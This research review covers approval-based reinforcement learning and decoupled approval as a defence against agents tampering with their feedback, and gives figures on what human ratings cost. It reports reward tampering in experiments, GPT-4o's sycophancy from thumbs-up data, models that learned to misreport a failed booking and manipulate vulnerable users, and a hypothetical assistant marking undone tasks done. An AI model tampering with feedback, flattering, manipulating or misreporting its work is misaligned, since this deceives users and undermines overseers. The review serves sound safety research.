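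*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the principle behind this with Alice, who plays a poor game of football but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. If Alice learns from the result alone, she will repeat her mistakes. She should compare the result with how well a team with Megan normally does, even though she found out how good Megan was only during the match. The paper proves that a baseline can use later information without causing bias if that information is independent of the action given the current state. The score minus such a baseline is also never more variable than the score minus an ordinary one. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) proves a similar result for baselines that use outside inputs to the environment.

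Ordinary approval learning fails the condition because the action that the rater scores also produces the next state. In the two-action example, the average score for each next state would equal the score itself. Subtracting that average from the score would leave zero, so the agent would learn nothing.

The next-state baseline would be harder to use in a larger environment. Exact next states seldom recur, so a network would have to predict the corruption from what the agent observes, and a block that has slid out of view may affect the score without appearing in the image. A poor estimate can also increase variance. Li, Tian and colleagues analysed baselines for language models that work in pairs in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). They found that an independent baseline never adds bias but reduces variance only if it is better than a baseline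 of zero.

### Every state needs its own judgement

An approval learner would need many queries even if nobody could tamper with its feedback. When the learner keeps a separate value for each action in each state, a score for one action in one state changes only that value. A neural network can generalise, so praise for picking up one apple also affects how the agent treats similar apples, but how much it generalises depends on the network and the task.

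Myopic optimisation increases the number of judgements needed. In a corridor 50 steps long with a reward at the far end, an ordinary Q-learner bases its estimate for each position partly on its estimate for the next, so the value of the reward spreads back to the entrance as it walks the corridor repeatedly. A discount factor of zero, which stops the agent from working towards later chances to tamper, also stops this spread. The rater then has to convey at each of the 50 positions that forwards is better than backwards, unless the network generalises from one position to another.

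In return, one approval carries more information than one sparse reward. The reward learner in the corridor learns nothing until it happens to reach the end, while the approval learner gets useful feedback on its first step. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) worked out how large this advantage can be. Their learner can ask an expert for the total future cost of each action, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. This is close to approval from a rater who foresees every consequence.

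They compared the two kinds of feedback on a branching tree, where the agent goes left or right at every junction and incurs a random cost only when it reaches a leaf. They measured *regret*, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy during learning. Over $N$ attempts on a tree with $S$ states, the regret of any learner that sees only the final costs grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{SN}$. A learner that gets exact scores from the expert can keep its regret to order $\ln S$, because once it knows the left branch is better, it never has to explore the right one. A tree with 20 levels has over a million states but only 19 junctions on the way to any leaf, so 38 exact scores are enough to find the best route.

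This argument depends on exact scores. If they are noisy, a learner that abandons half the tree after one comparison may permanently lose the best leaf. Sun and colleagues showed that learning on the tree can still be fast if the noisy scores are correct on average. But they proved that in the worst case, when states have nothing in common, regret grows at least with the square root of the number of states, even if each attempt lasts one step. The learner then needs a number of attempts proportional to the number of states to bring the average shortfall per attempt down to a given level. Decoupled approval is similar, because corruption makes its scores noisy but leaves the differences between actions correct on average.

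The experiments support the claim that expert scores speed up learning. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing itself upright, an ordinary policy-gradient method often failed to improve within the time allowed, because a random policy almost never earns a reward. The agent with expert scores ended up 5.8% better than the expert. But the expert was a trained network, and the agent could use its score for every possible action at every step, with 50 attempts of up to 200 steps between updates. The agent needed relatively few attempts to learn, but it used far more judgements than a person could supply.

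### Why old scores are hard to reuse

When scores cost money, we would like to use each one many times. DA-PG builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that trains on each batch of data for a few rounds and then discards it. Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, identify this as a main reason such methods need so much data. PPO discards the batch because the gradient formula assumes that the actions came from the current policy, which is no longer true after several updates.

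Importance weighting can correct for the difference. The learner multiplies each old score by its action's probability under the current policy divided by that action's probability under the policy that drew it. In decoupled approval, exact weights would keep the protection against tampering, since the weight depends only on the queried action and the corruption depends only on the taken one. But the weights vary widely once the two policies differ a lot, which adds noise. Montenegro and colleagues' performance bounds suggest reusing data only from recent policies that are close to one another. PPO limits how much the weights can affect an update, which keeps training stable but means that the corruption no longer cancels exactly.

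According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all reinforcement learning on language models uses fresh samples for a few steps and then discards them, and new samples are relatively easy to produce because this requires only running the model. Developers mostly accept the waste for that reason, but the reason does not apply to scores that a person has to supply.

Reusing a model's old attempts can work if the reuse is limited. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) stored a language model's attempts at mathematics problems, deleted those past a certain age, and mixed the rest with fresh attempts. On models of three sizes, this beat both the standard method and unrestricted reuse. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives an old attempt less weight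 the more updates the model has had since, because the attempt's usefulness falls exponentially as the policy changes. Yoo and colleagues used rewards that a program could verify, so their experiments do not measure how many human judgements reuse would save.

Human scores also go out of date because raters' standards change. Knox and Stone suspected this in 2009, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest path that avoided certain squares, scoring every step from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script in which it took the same safe but roundabout path for every group in the third round, after behaving worse, the same or better in the first two, depending on the group. People who had seen worse behaviour gave the first step of the third round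 an average score of +9.8, while those who had seen the same behaviour gave it −18.3 and those who had seen better gave it −10.8.

A trainer may therefore praise an action early in training and criticize it later, even though its consequences have not changed. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this useful because the agent can use such scores to judge whether it is improving, and the trainer can give less feedback as a good habit forms. A policy-gradient learner can benefit because it uses each score soon after receiving it, but a learner that averages scores from all of training mixes early praise with later criticism.

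### Confounding

Averaging over the whole of training causes a more serious problem, which can restore the incentive to tamper. Under any one policy, the action the agent takes and the action it asks about are drawn independently. But when the policy comes to favour the corrupting action, the agent takes and queries that action more often. Queries about the corrupting action therefore tend to coincide with corruption in data from many policies. This is *confounding*, in which a common cause, here the policy, makes two things vary together although neither affects the other.

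Suppose the agent in the two-action example tampers on 10% of steps in the first half of training and 90% in the second, and its queries follow the same proportions.

| Average score | First half | Second half | Both halves pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries about the good action | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Queries about the corrupting action | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |

The good action scores 1 higher than the corrupting action in each half but 5.4 lower in the pooled data. This happens because most queries about the good action come from the half with little corruption, while most queries about the corrupting action come from the half with a lot. More queries in the same proportions would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

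DA-QL keeps a running average of this kind. When Uesato and colleagues ran it without a correction, they saw the estimate for the good action climb slowly until it overtook the estimate for tampering, and then drop suddenly. While the agent favours tampering, its occasional queries about the good action mostly return 11, which raises the estimate. Once the good action has the higher estimate, the agent mostly takes it, the corruption stops, and the same query returns 1. The estimate then falls, and the agent goes back to tampering.

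The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides the size of each update by the probability of the query. In the example above, the correction gives both halves of training equal weight for each action. The averages become 6 for the good action and 5 for the corrupting one, which restores the true gap. The correction requires more queries, because a single corrupted score can move the estimate for a rarely queried action a long way. To keep the updates within bounds, DA-QL also has to keep querying every action at some minimum rate, including those it has almost stopped taking.

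Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-action example from random starting values and recorded in how many runs the agent came to choose the good action on more than 80% of steps.

| Algorithm | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| DA-QL with the correction | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| Ordinary approval Q-learning | 0% |
| DA-PG | 95% |
| Ordinary approval policy gradients | 0% |

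DA-PG avoids confounding without a correction because it uses each score only to update the policy that generated the query, then discards it. Discarding scores is also why it needs so many queries. Its few failures came from very unfavourable starting values, which left the agent exploring too little to find the better action. Without the correction, DA-QL's result depended on where it started. If tampering was unlikely at first, DA-QL often learned the good action, whereas ordinary approval Q-learning went straight to tampering from the same start.

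The evidence from the 3D world is weaker. The correction reduced tampering in Unlock Door. In Seek-Avoid, DA-QL tampered slightly less without the correction (in 1% of episodes), but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found the same kind of confounding in a task without a rater, where an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered the agent's immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point, so a myopic agent should always defect. Yet in three of five runs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so most of its rewards for cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and most of its rewards for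 defecting came just after it had defected, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked at least as good as defection, although defecting always gave half a point more at that step.

A discount factor of zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour if the learner pools data in which its own earlier actions determine the state. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it no longer faced the results of its own last action. The method worked in this task but not in their simulation of a news recommender.

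## What ratings cost, and what happens when users give them free

The agents in the 3D world trained for about 100 million steps and sent a query at each step. If a person could answer a query in four seconds, which is long enough to look at a picture of a room and press a number, answering them all would take about 111,000 hours. One rater working 2,000 hours a year would need about 55 years.

This is an upper bound, because Uesato and colleagues were not trying to save queries and many of their runs levelled off early. If one score in a hundred had been enough, scoring would have taken about 1,100 hours, or just over half a year of full-time work for one person.

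Raters would also struggle to keep up with the agents, which took their 100 million steps in eight hours, or nearly 3,500 a second. At four seconds a score, about 14,000 people would have to rate at the same time. Slower rating would hold up the learning, since DA-PG cannot use old scores. The Nation reported in 2025 that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. At four seconds a score, they would need two working weeks to rate 100 million steps. A large company could pay for that, but few research groups could.

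### What raters earn

GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that full-time "super raters", who included writers and teachers, earned $28 to $32. It adds that GlobalLogic later hired people through other contractors at $18 to $22. Google told the Guardian that such ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models. At $16 to $21 an hour, 111,000 hours of rating would cost $1.8 million to $2.3 million in wages.

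Experts cost far more. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At the attorneys' rate, the same 111,000 hours would cost $44 million. Most legal work pays less than $400 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, shows median offers for law roles in early December 2026 ranging from $20 an hour on one platform to $141 on another.

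Developers also pay more than the raters receive. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for OpenAI, Anthropic and others, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to those experts. The Information reported these figures, which 茄子 (2026) cites in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At that ratio, each dollar that reaches an expert costs the developer about $1.50. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, covers the unpaid training, waiting for work and time pressure that raters bear themselves.

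### How long a judgement takes

Rating text usually takes longer than four seconds. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items each in a dataset about harmlessness and another about helpfulness. They took just under a minute per item on average, even after the researchers removed pauses of more than 30 seconds. When raters also explained their reasoning aloud, the total rose to about six minutes. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to read a deliberately difficult question and two long answers and choose the better answer.

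The table converts these times into wages, at $20 an hour for a general rater and $400 for a highly paid expert.

| Judgement | Time | At $20 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a picture (assumed) | 4 seconds | $0.02 | $0.44 |
| Verdict on a conversation | 57 seconds | $0.32 | $6.33 |
| The same, with spoken reasons | 6 minutes | $2.00 | $40 |
| Choice between two long answers | 419 seconds | $2.33 | $47 |

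Reported prices fall in a similar range. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training models to predict human preferences, estimated that each comparison of two answers cost $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 raters together made 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. At that pace, 100 million comparisons would take more than 700 years.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) price human feedback at $1.30 per comparison in *Human or Synthetic?* They divided what a project published in 2022 spent on crowdworkers, at least $60,000, by the number of conversations it paid for. The figure is therefore an old estimate of what a similar dataset would cost to collect.

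Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,069 judgements of legal documents from practising attorneys for *JudgmentBench*. They valued the attorneys' time at about $48,500, or $16 per judgement. Much of the work was unpaid, so they priced time given through law firms at $1,000 an hour and time supplied by a data company at $125 an hour.

### Price per label and information per label

A cheap label is poor value if the learner gains little from it. Banerjee and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on people's choices between summaries. Before training, an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 41% of the time. After 230 human comparisons, worth about $300, that rate fell to 20%. The model needed around 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to get back to where it started, and reached 53% after 12,000.

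The researchers suspect that a small set of examples damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve on it. Two other models, which could barely summarise at first, showed no such dip. The source of the labels mattered as well. One widely used set of human preferences gave substantially worse results than another, and cleaning the data did not close the gap. (AI-generated comparisons, at one or two cents each, did at least as well as human ones at every budget where the researchers tried both.)

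Disagreement between raters gives a rough idea of how much a single label is worth. Two members of the team independently judged the same 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed on 80% of the comparisons about helpfulness but only 60% of those about summaries, where guessing would give about 50%. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability $q$, independently of the other. They then agree with probability

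$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 80% implies that $q$ is about 0.89, and a rate of 60% implies about 0.72. Information theory measures what such an answer is worth in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An answer that is right with probability $q$ carries

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. This gives 0.49 bits for helpfulness and 0.15 for summaries. So at the same price per label, information about summaries costs about three times as much. With only 50 comparisons per task, the ratio is approximate.

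The calculation treats disagreement as random error that extra labels average out, but some of it isn't random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference from cues in the question. They found that inconsistent answers in two datasets leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Buying more labels from the same raters would make the estimates more precise but would not remove such a bias.

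The way a question is worded or structured affects both how long raters take to answer and how informative their answers are. Yang and colleagues had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Attorneys then either scored the documents against detailed checklists or compared them in pairs. The comparisons took less than half the time and recovered the intended order much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match) against 0.15 for the checklists. This shows that a more laborious judgement can be less informative, but not that approval scores are a bad way to ask, since they are simpler than checklists.

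The choice of rater also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models with a reliability parameter for each rater. The learner can then choose the question and the rater together to get as much information as possible from a limited budget.

Raters can also provide more data from each reading. In the experiment with long answers, the researchers asked some raters to choose an answer and mark the passages they liked and disliked. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone, because raters spent most of the time reading. Each disliked passage yielded an extra training pair, so one sitting produced about ten pairs instead of one. These pairs are less useful than ten from separate sittings because they share one rater's mood and misunderstandings.

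Approval learning could save effort in the same way, because a rater who already understands a situation can score a second action with little extra work. As in the two-action example, the difference between two scores given at the same moment would also be free of query-independent corruption.

### Judging an action nobody took

A decoupled query can take more work to answer than an ordinary one because the rater often has to imagine a result instead of watching it. The taken and queried actions coincide with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$, which depends on the policy. With four equally likely actions, this probability is one quarter, so three queries in four concern an action the agent did not take. Once the agent takes one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, only about 6% of queries do. The extra work is therefore heaviest early in training, when the agent still tries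 many different actions.

Letting raters see the result may be unsafe even when the action they rate is the one the assistant took. Suppose the assistant from the earlier examples can mark a task as done without doing it. A rater who sees the tick mark will overrate that action when asked about it, but will have no reason to overrate a reminder. The corruption then depends on which action the rater is asked about, so the proof that it cancels no longer holds. To avoid this, raters would have to judge every action from the situation beforehand, imagining all the results, including those that occurred.

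Nobody appears to have timed people on decoupled queries. If imagining a result took 12 seconds where watching it took 4, the upper bound would rise from 111,000 hours to 333,000. Raters would probably make more mistakes as well, and mistakes increase the number of queries. In the two-action example, where the true gap is 1, tampering adds $L$ to a score with probability $p$. If the rater's own scores also vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of queries needed for each action becomes

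$$n = 8\big(L^2p(1-p) + \sigma^2\big).$$

For an agent that tampers on 5% of steps and gains 10 points each time, the number rises from 38 to 46 if the rater's scores vary by 1 point, and to 70 if they vary by 2. So the rater's errors can add almost as much noise as occasional tampering.

Some actions are easier to imagine than others, and Uesato and colleagues note that people would find it more natural to supervise where a robot chooses to go than its individual motor commands. They also suggest that AI could help the supervisor judge actions, but a learner that helps judge its own actions has another way to influence its score.

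### Ratings that users give in passing

Companies that run chatbots can collect ratings from their users without paying for them. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or pick the better of two answers shown side by side. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies these side-by-side comparisons. Users know what they wanted from the answer, which a paid rater has to guess.

An OpenAI update in April 2025 shows what can go wrong. On 24 April the company began releasing a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full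 rollback the next day.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In the company's early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI wrote that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates these causes. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

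OpenAI's release tests did not catch the problem. None was designed to detect sycophancy, the general evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. That response consisted partly of thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on such a test whether or not it has become more useful.

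OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. Free ratings thus created a need for experts to check them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because, he said, "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong".

In a controlled study, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to misreport a failed booking. They also varied the share of users who were open to manipulation. Even when only 2% were, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The study shows that this training method teaches models to target the few users who reward manipulation, but it cannot show how often real people would do so, because the users were simulated.

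A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose every user's true rating is 7 for an honest answer and 2 for a manipulative one, but the manipulation works on 2% of users, who give the manipulative answer a 10.

| What the model does | Average rating received | Average true approval |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers honestly | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Manipulates everyone | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable 2% | 7.06 | 6.90 |

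A model gains from manipulation if it can tell users apart, but not otherwise. When it does manipulate, a test on a sample of users would still show a tiny improvement. The definition of aligned update incentives avoids this problem by requiring that true approval not fall in any state. The state includes which user the model is talking to, so a gain among the 98% cannot offset harm to the rest.

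### Why free ratings fail the incentive test

Approval-based learning needs ratings that take later consequences into account, which a thumbs-up usually doesn't. Someone who clicks a few seconds after reading an answer has mostly judged how it felt to read. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A myopic learner trained on such clicks could suggest a game when the user needs to book a train, because it considers only the user's immediate satisfaction.

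The feedback is also fully coupled, because users rate an answer after it has already affected them. An answer that satisfies the user by misleading them can therefore beat a better one, as the flattering message beat the reminder, even if the learner never plans beyond the current reply.

Sycophancy can occur without tampering. If users enjoy agreement and would say so on reflection, their ratings are accurate, and the company has chosen a poor measure of usefulness. The ratings are corrupt if the flattery changes how users judge. It is unclear from OpenAI's account which of these happened, and both may have. Decoupling could help only where the ratings are corrupt.

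Decoupling would be hard to apply to written answers, even against corruption. The chatbot would give the user one answer and ask for a rating of another, drawn independently. But the user has to read the second answer to rate it, so a persuasive answer can raise its own rating. The guarantee excludes this self-aggrandizing case. Side-by-side comparisons have the same weakness, because the text of each answer can persuade the user to choose it.

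In a simulated room, by contrast, a rater can consider the action "push the block" without the block being pushed. A chatbot could come closer to this by asking about a description of an answer ("agree that the plan is good") instead of the answer itself, but the rating would then miss mistakes in the wording. It could also ask someone outside the conversation, who has less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at the user and hasn't been influenced by the earlier exchange. That person can still fall for a convincing falsehood, and would need time to read the conversation and expect to be paid for it.

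## Live human trainers: Deep TAMER and Deep COACH

Uesato and colleagues cited two experiments with live human trainers as evidence that approval learning can be fast. In one, people taught an agent to play an Atari bowling game in 15 minutes. In the other, researchers taught agents simple tasks in Minecraft with fewer than 100 signals per run.

### Fifteen minutes of bowling

TAMER, the algorithm from Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, predicts a trainer's feedback with a linear model. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network so that the agent could learn from screen images.

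Deep TAMER was tested on Bowling, a video game that follows the rules of ten-pin bowling and has a top score of 270. At each step the agent moves up, moves down, bowls or does nothing, and it can spin the ball once on its way down the lane. Algorithms that learned from the game's points had trained for days and scored between 35 and 70.

Nine people each played two games and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. They then spent 15 minutes training a new agent, which acted about 20 times a second. The trainers gave a signal roughly every 25 steps, or around 1,000 in a session. On average, the agents passed their trainers' average score after about seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents finished with better scores than their own trainers. Nine other people used the original TAMER, and their agents learned nothing useful from the images.

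The trainers had played only two recorded games, so their scores were not a demanding benchmark. Still, the result shows that people can recognise good play without being able to produce it reliably. A session lasted about 18,000 steps at 20 steps a second, compared with roughly 100 million steps for the agents in the 3D world.

### Judging an action against current behaviour

TAMER and Deep TAMER treat a score as a fixed property of an action in a given state, whereas COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats it as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues introduced COACH alongside their dog-training study, in which people praised a mediocre route only if the dog had previously done worse.

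COACH assumes that feedback resembles the *advantage function*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of that value over the actions the policy would choose. Suppose doing nothing is worth 2 to the assistant's user, suggesting a game 4 and sending a reminder 8. If the assistant nearly always does nothing, $V$ is about 2, so the game gets feedback of +2 and the reminder +6. Once it nearly always sends the reminder, $V$ is about 8. The game then gets −4 and the reminder 0, so the user can stop giving feedback.

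COACH puts this feedback into the policy-gradient update in place of the score. Subtracting the baseline $V$ does not change the expected update, because $V$ does not depend on the action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH reaches a local optimum if the trainer's feedback equals $Q^\pi$ minus any number that is the same for every action. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that also credits earlier actions, if the feedback equals the advantage.

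Real trainers may not give feedback of that kind. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions. Each algorithm's convergence depends on interpreting the feedback correctly.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that a reward can discourage the behavior it was meant to reinforce if the algorithm interprets it wrongly. They used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave a single reward for staying, and the robot moved forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a lower score than the earlier burst, so its estimate for staying fell below its estimate for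 moving. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

Participants in MacGlashan's dog-training study partly adapted their scores to the dog's current behaviour without being asked, which Uesato and colleagues suspected people would find unnatural. However, comparing a dog with its past performance is easier than predicting what its present habits will lead to.

### Fewer than 100 signals in Minecraft

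*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which combines COACH with a neural network. The agent could go forward, turn left or turn right in a square Minecraft room with a gold block in the middle. Its tasks were to walk to the block and to patrol the edge of the room clockwise.

Two of the researchers trained the agents themselves and slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed so they had time to react. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 signals. Most of these were criticisms given early in training, and the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved.

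The researchers also trained Deep TAMER agents on both tasks. The agents learned to reach the block but needed many feedback signals before their behaviour visibly changed. On patrol they stopped frequently, and in some runs they forgot what they had learned and never relearned it. Deep COACH also had lapses but nearly always corrected itself. The comparison is weak evidence that Deep COACH is better, because its designers were the trainers and ran each task only three or five times.

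### What saved the feedback

Both methods reduced the need for feedback by training an image encoder in advance, keeping the rest of the network very small, reusing every signal, and applying each signal to several recent actions.

| | Deep TAMER | Deep COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each observation | 51,200 | 21,168 |
| Numbers after encoding | 100 | 100 |
| Weights that feedback adjusts | About 2,000 | At most about 4,000 |
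| Available actions | 4 | 3 |
| Signals per run | About 1,000 | Fewer than 100 |
| Steps that one signal can affect | About 76 | Up to 10 |

**Training the encoder.** Before anyone gives feedback, the agent acts at random and collects images (10,000 in the Minecraft experiment). The researchers use these to train two networks, which together form an *autoencoder*. The encoder compresses each image into 100 numbers, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the image from them. The training target is the image itself, so nobody has to label anything. The researchers then discard the decoder and freeze the encoder, so later feedback cannot change it.

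Deep TAMER's encoder has about 76,000 weights, so the trainer's signals have to set only about one weight in 40. Deep COACH also adds a strong bonus for randomness, which keeps the probabilities of the three actions close together. A few signals can then change which action is most likely, so the trainer soon sees the agent respond.

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH both reuse the trainer's signals. Deep TAMER learns from each new signal immediately and from a random sample of old ones every ten steps. At every step, Deep COACH samples 16 stored stretches of behaviour, each ending in a signal. A 500-step patrol run therefore involves about 8,000 draws from fewer than 100 signals, so the agent learns from each signal around 80 times or more on average.

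**Crediting several actions.** A live trainer reacts late and comments on only some of what the agent does. Deep TAMER therefore applies each piece of feedback to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, giving each step a small, equal weight. Warnell and colleagues also tried putting most of the weight on the most recent actions, but this worked less well. Their trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

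Deep COACH uses an *eligibility trace*, a running total of recent policy gradients that fades at each step. Each signal from the trainer changes the policy's weights in the direction of this total. With the fading factor set to 0.35, the latest action counts in full, the one before it is scaled by 0.35, and the one before that by about 0.12. A signal applies to at most the last ten steps, and never to steps before the previous signal.

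### Learning from unscored experience

Uesato and colleagues suggest semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a remedy for the data problem and connect both experiments with it. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a car that learns with rewards on closed courses, then keeps learning without them on public roads.

Their method first trains a policy where rewards are available and records its behaviour. It then treats the recordings as demonstrations of good behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain them. As the agent practises in situations without rewards, the method alternates between updating the inferred reward function and updating the policy. In one simulated task, a running robot received rewards for jumping a 0.2-metre wall and had to learn to clear a 0.5-metre wall without rewards.

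Across four such tasks, policies trained only where rewards were available succeeded 56% to 75% of the time. The semi-supervised method raised this to between 79% and 98%. On two of the tasks it beat a policy trained with the true reward everywhere, probably because the inferred reward gave more useful guidance along the way.

The encoders in Deep TAMER and Deep COACH use unscored experience to learn what the screen looks like, but not which actions are good, and they stop learning before the trainer begins. Finn and colleagues go further and use unscored experience to work out the goal. Their method limits the number of situations with rewards, but it doesn't limit how many rewards the agent can collect in them. In approval learning, their method could spare a person from supervising every new setting, but the first setting might still need as many scores as before.

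The method could also carry tampering into new settings. It assumes that the agent's earlier behaviour was good, so if the agent had learned to push a register, the inferred reward would favour pushing registers elsewhere.

### Simple tasks and practised trainers

The two experiments show that approval learning can be fast on small tasks. In Bowling, the player repeatedly makes the same few decisions: where to stand, when to release the ball and whether to spin it. The Minecraft room contains one object. An encoder trained on random behaviour works in these settings because random behaviour shows the agent nearly everything it will need to see. An agent that acted at random in a large building might never get past the first door, so its encoder would be trained without images of the other rooms.

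The training times also exclude practice. Deep TAMER's trainers practised for ten minutes before each recorded 15-minute session, and the researchers did not count the feedback given during practice. Including practice, each agent took 25 minutes of a person's time, worth about $8 at $20 an hour. Deep COACH's trainers knew the algorithm and did a warm-up run before each recorded one. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with people unfamiliar with the algorithm to future work.

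Later studies have recruited such people in larger numbers. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained TAMER agents for up to 15 minutes without practice. *CREW* (2024) extended Deep TAMER to continuous actions, such as turning by any angle, and had 50 people guide its agents for 30 minutes. *GUIDE* (2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or algorithms and paid them $20 a session. They gave feedback for ten minutes on Bowling, a treasure hunt or hide-and-seek, then the agents trained for ten more minutes without them. These tasks are still small, and in *CREW* each round of the treasure hunt or hide-and-seek lasts at most 15 seconds.

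More informative feedback can reduce the number of labels needed. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with directions such as "more to the left", using simulated raters. Guiding an agent's exploration equally well took five times as many scores as directions in a billiards game and almost ten times as many in robot navigation. In both tasks the agent also received a reward from the environment, so it did not have to learn from feedback alone.

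The researchers then gave 500 directions themselves in under 40 minutes. Each took less than five seconds on average, close to the four seconds assumed earlier for scoring a picture. The resulting policy steered a four-legged robot through real obstacle courses. But when the researchers moved a trained policy to a very different simulated building, human feedback did not improve it.

Other researchers have added signals that require no human time. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* that learning only from a person's corrections would take too many queries. They combine corrections with a rough, automatically computed reward, and use the agent's own network to label the states that nobody has corrected.

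Raters also need to see enough behaviour to judge it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) asked people to rate clips of simulated behaviour in sessions of about an hour. It allowed clips of up to 200 steps because 50 steps were too few to judge some behaviours. A person scoring a single action out of context could face the same problem.

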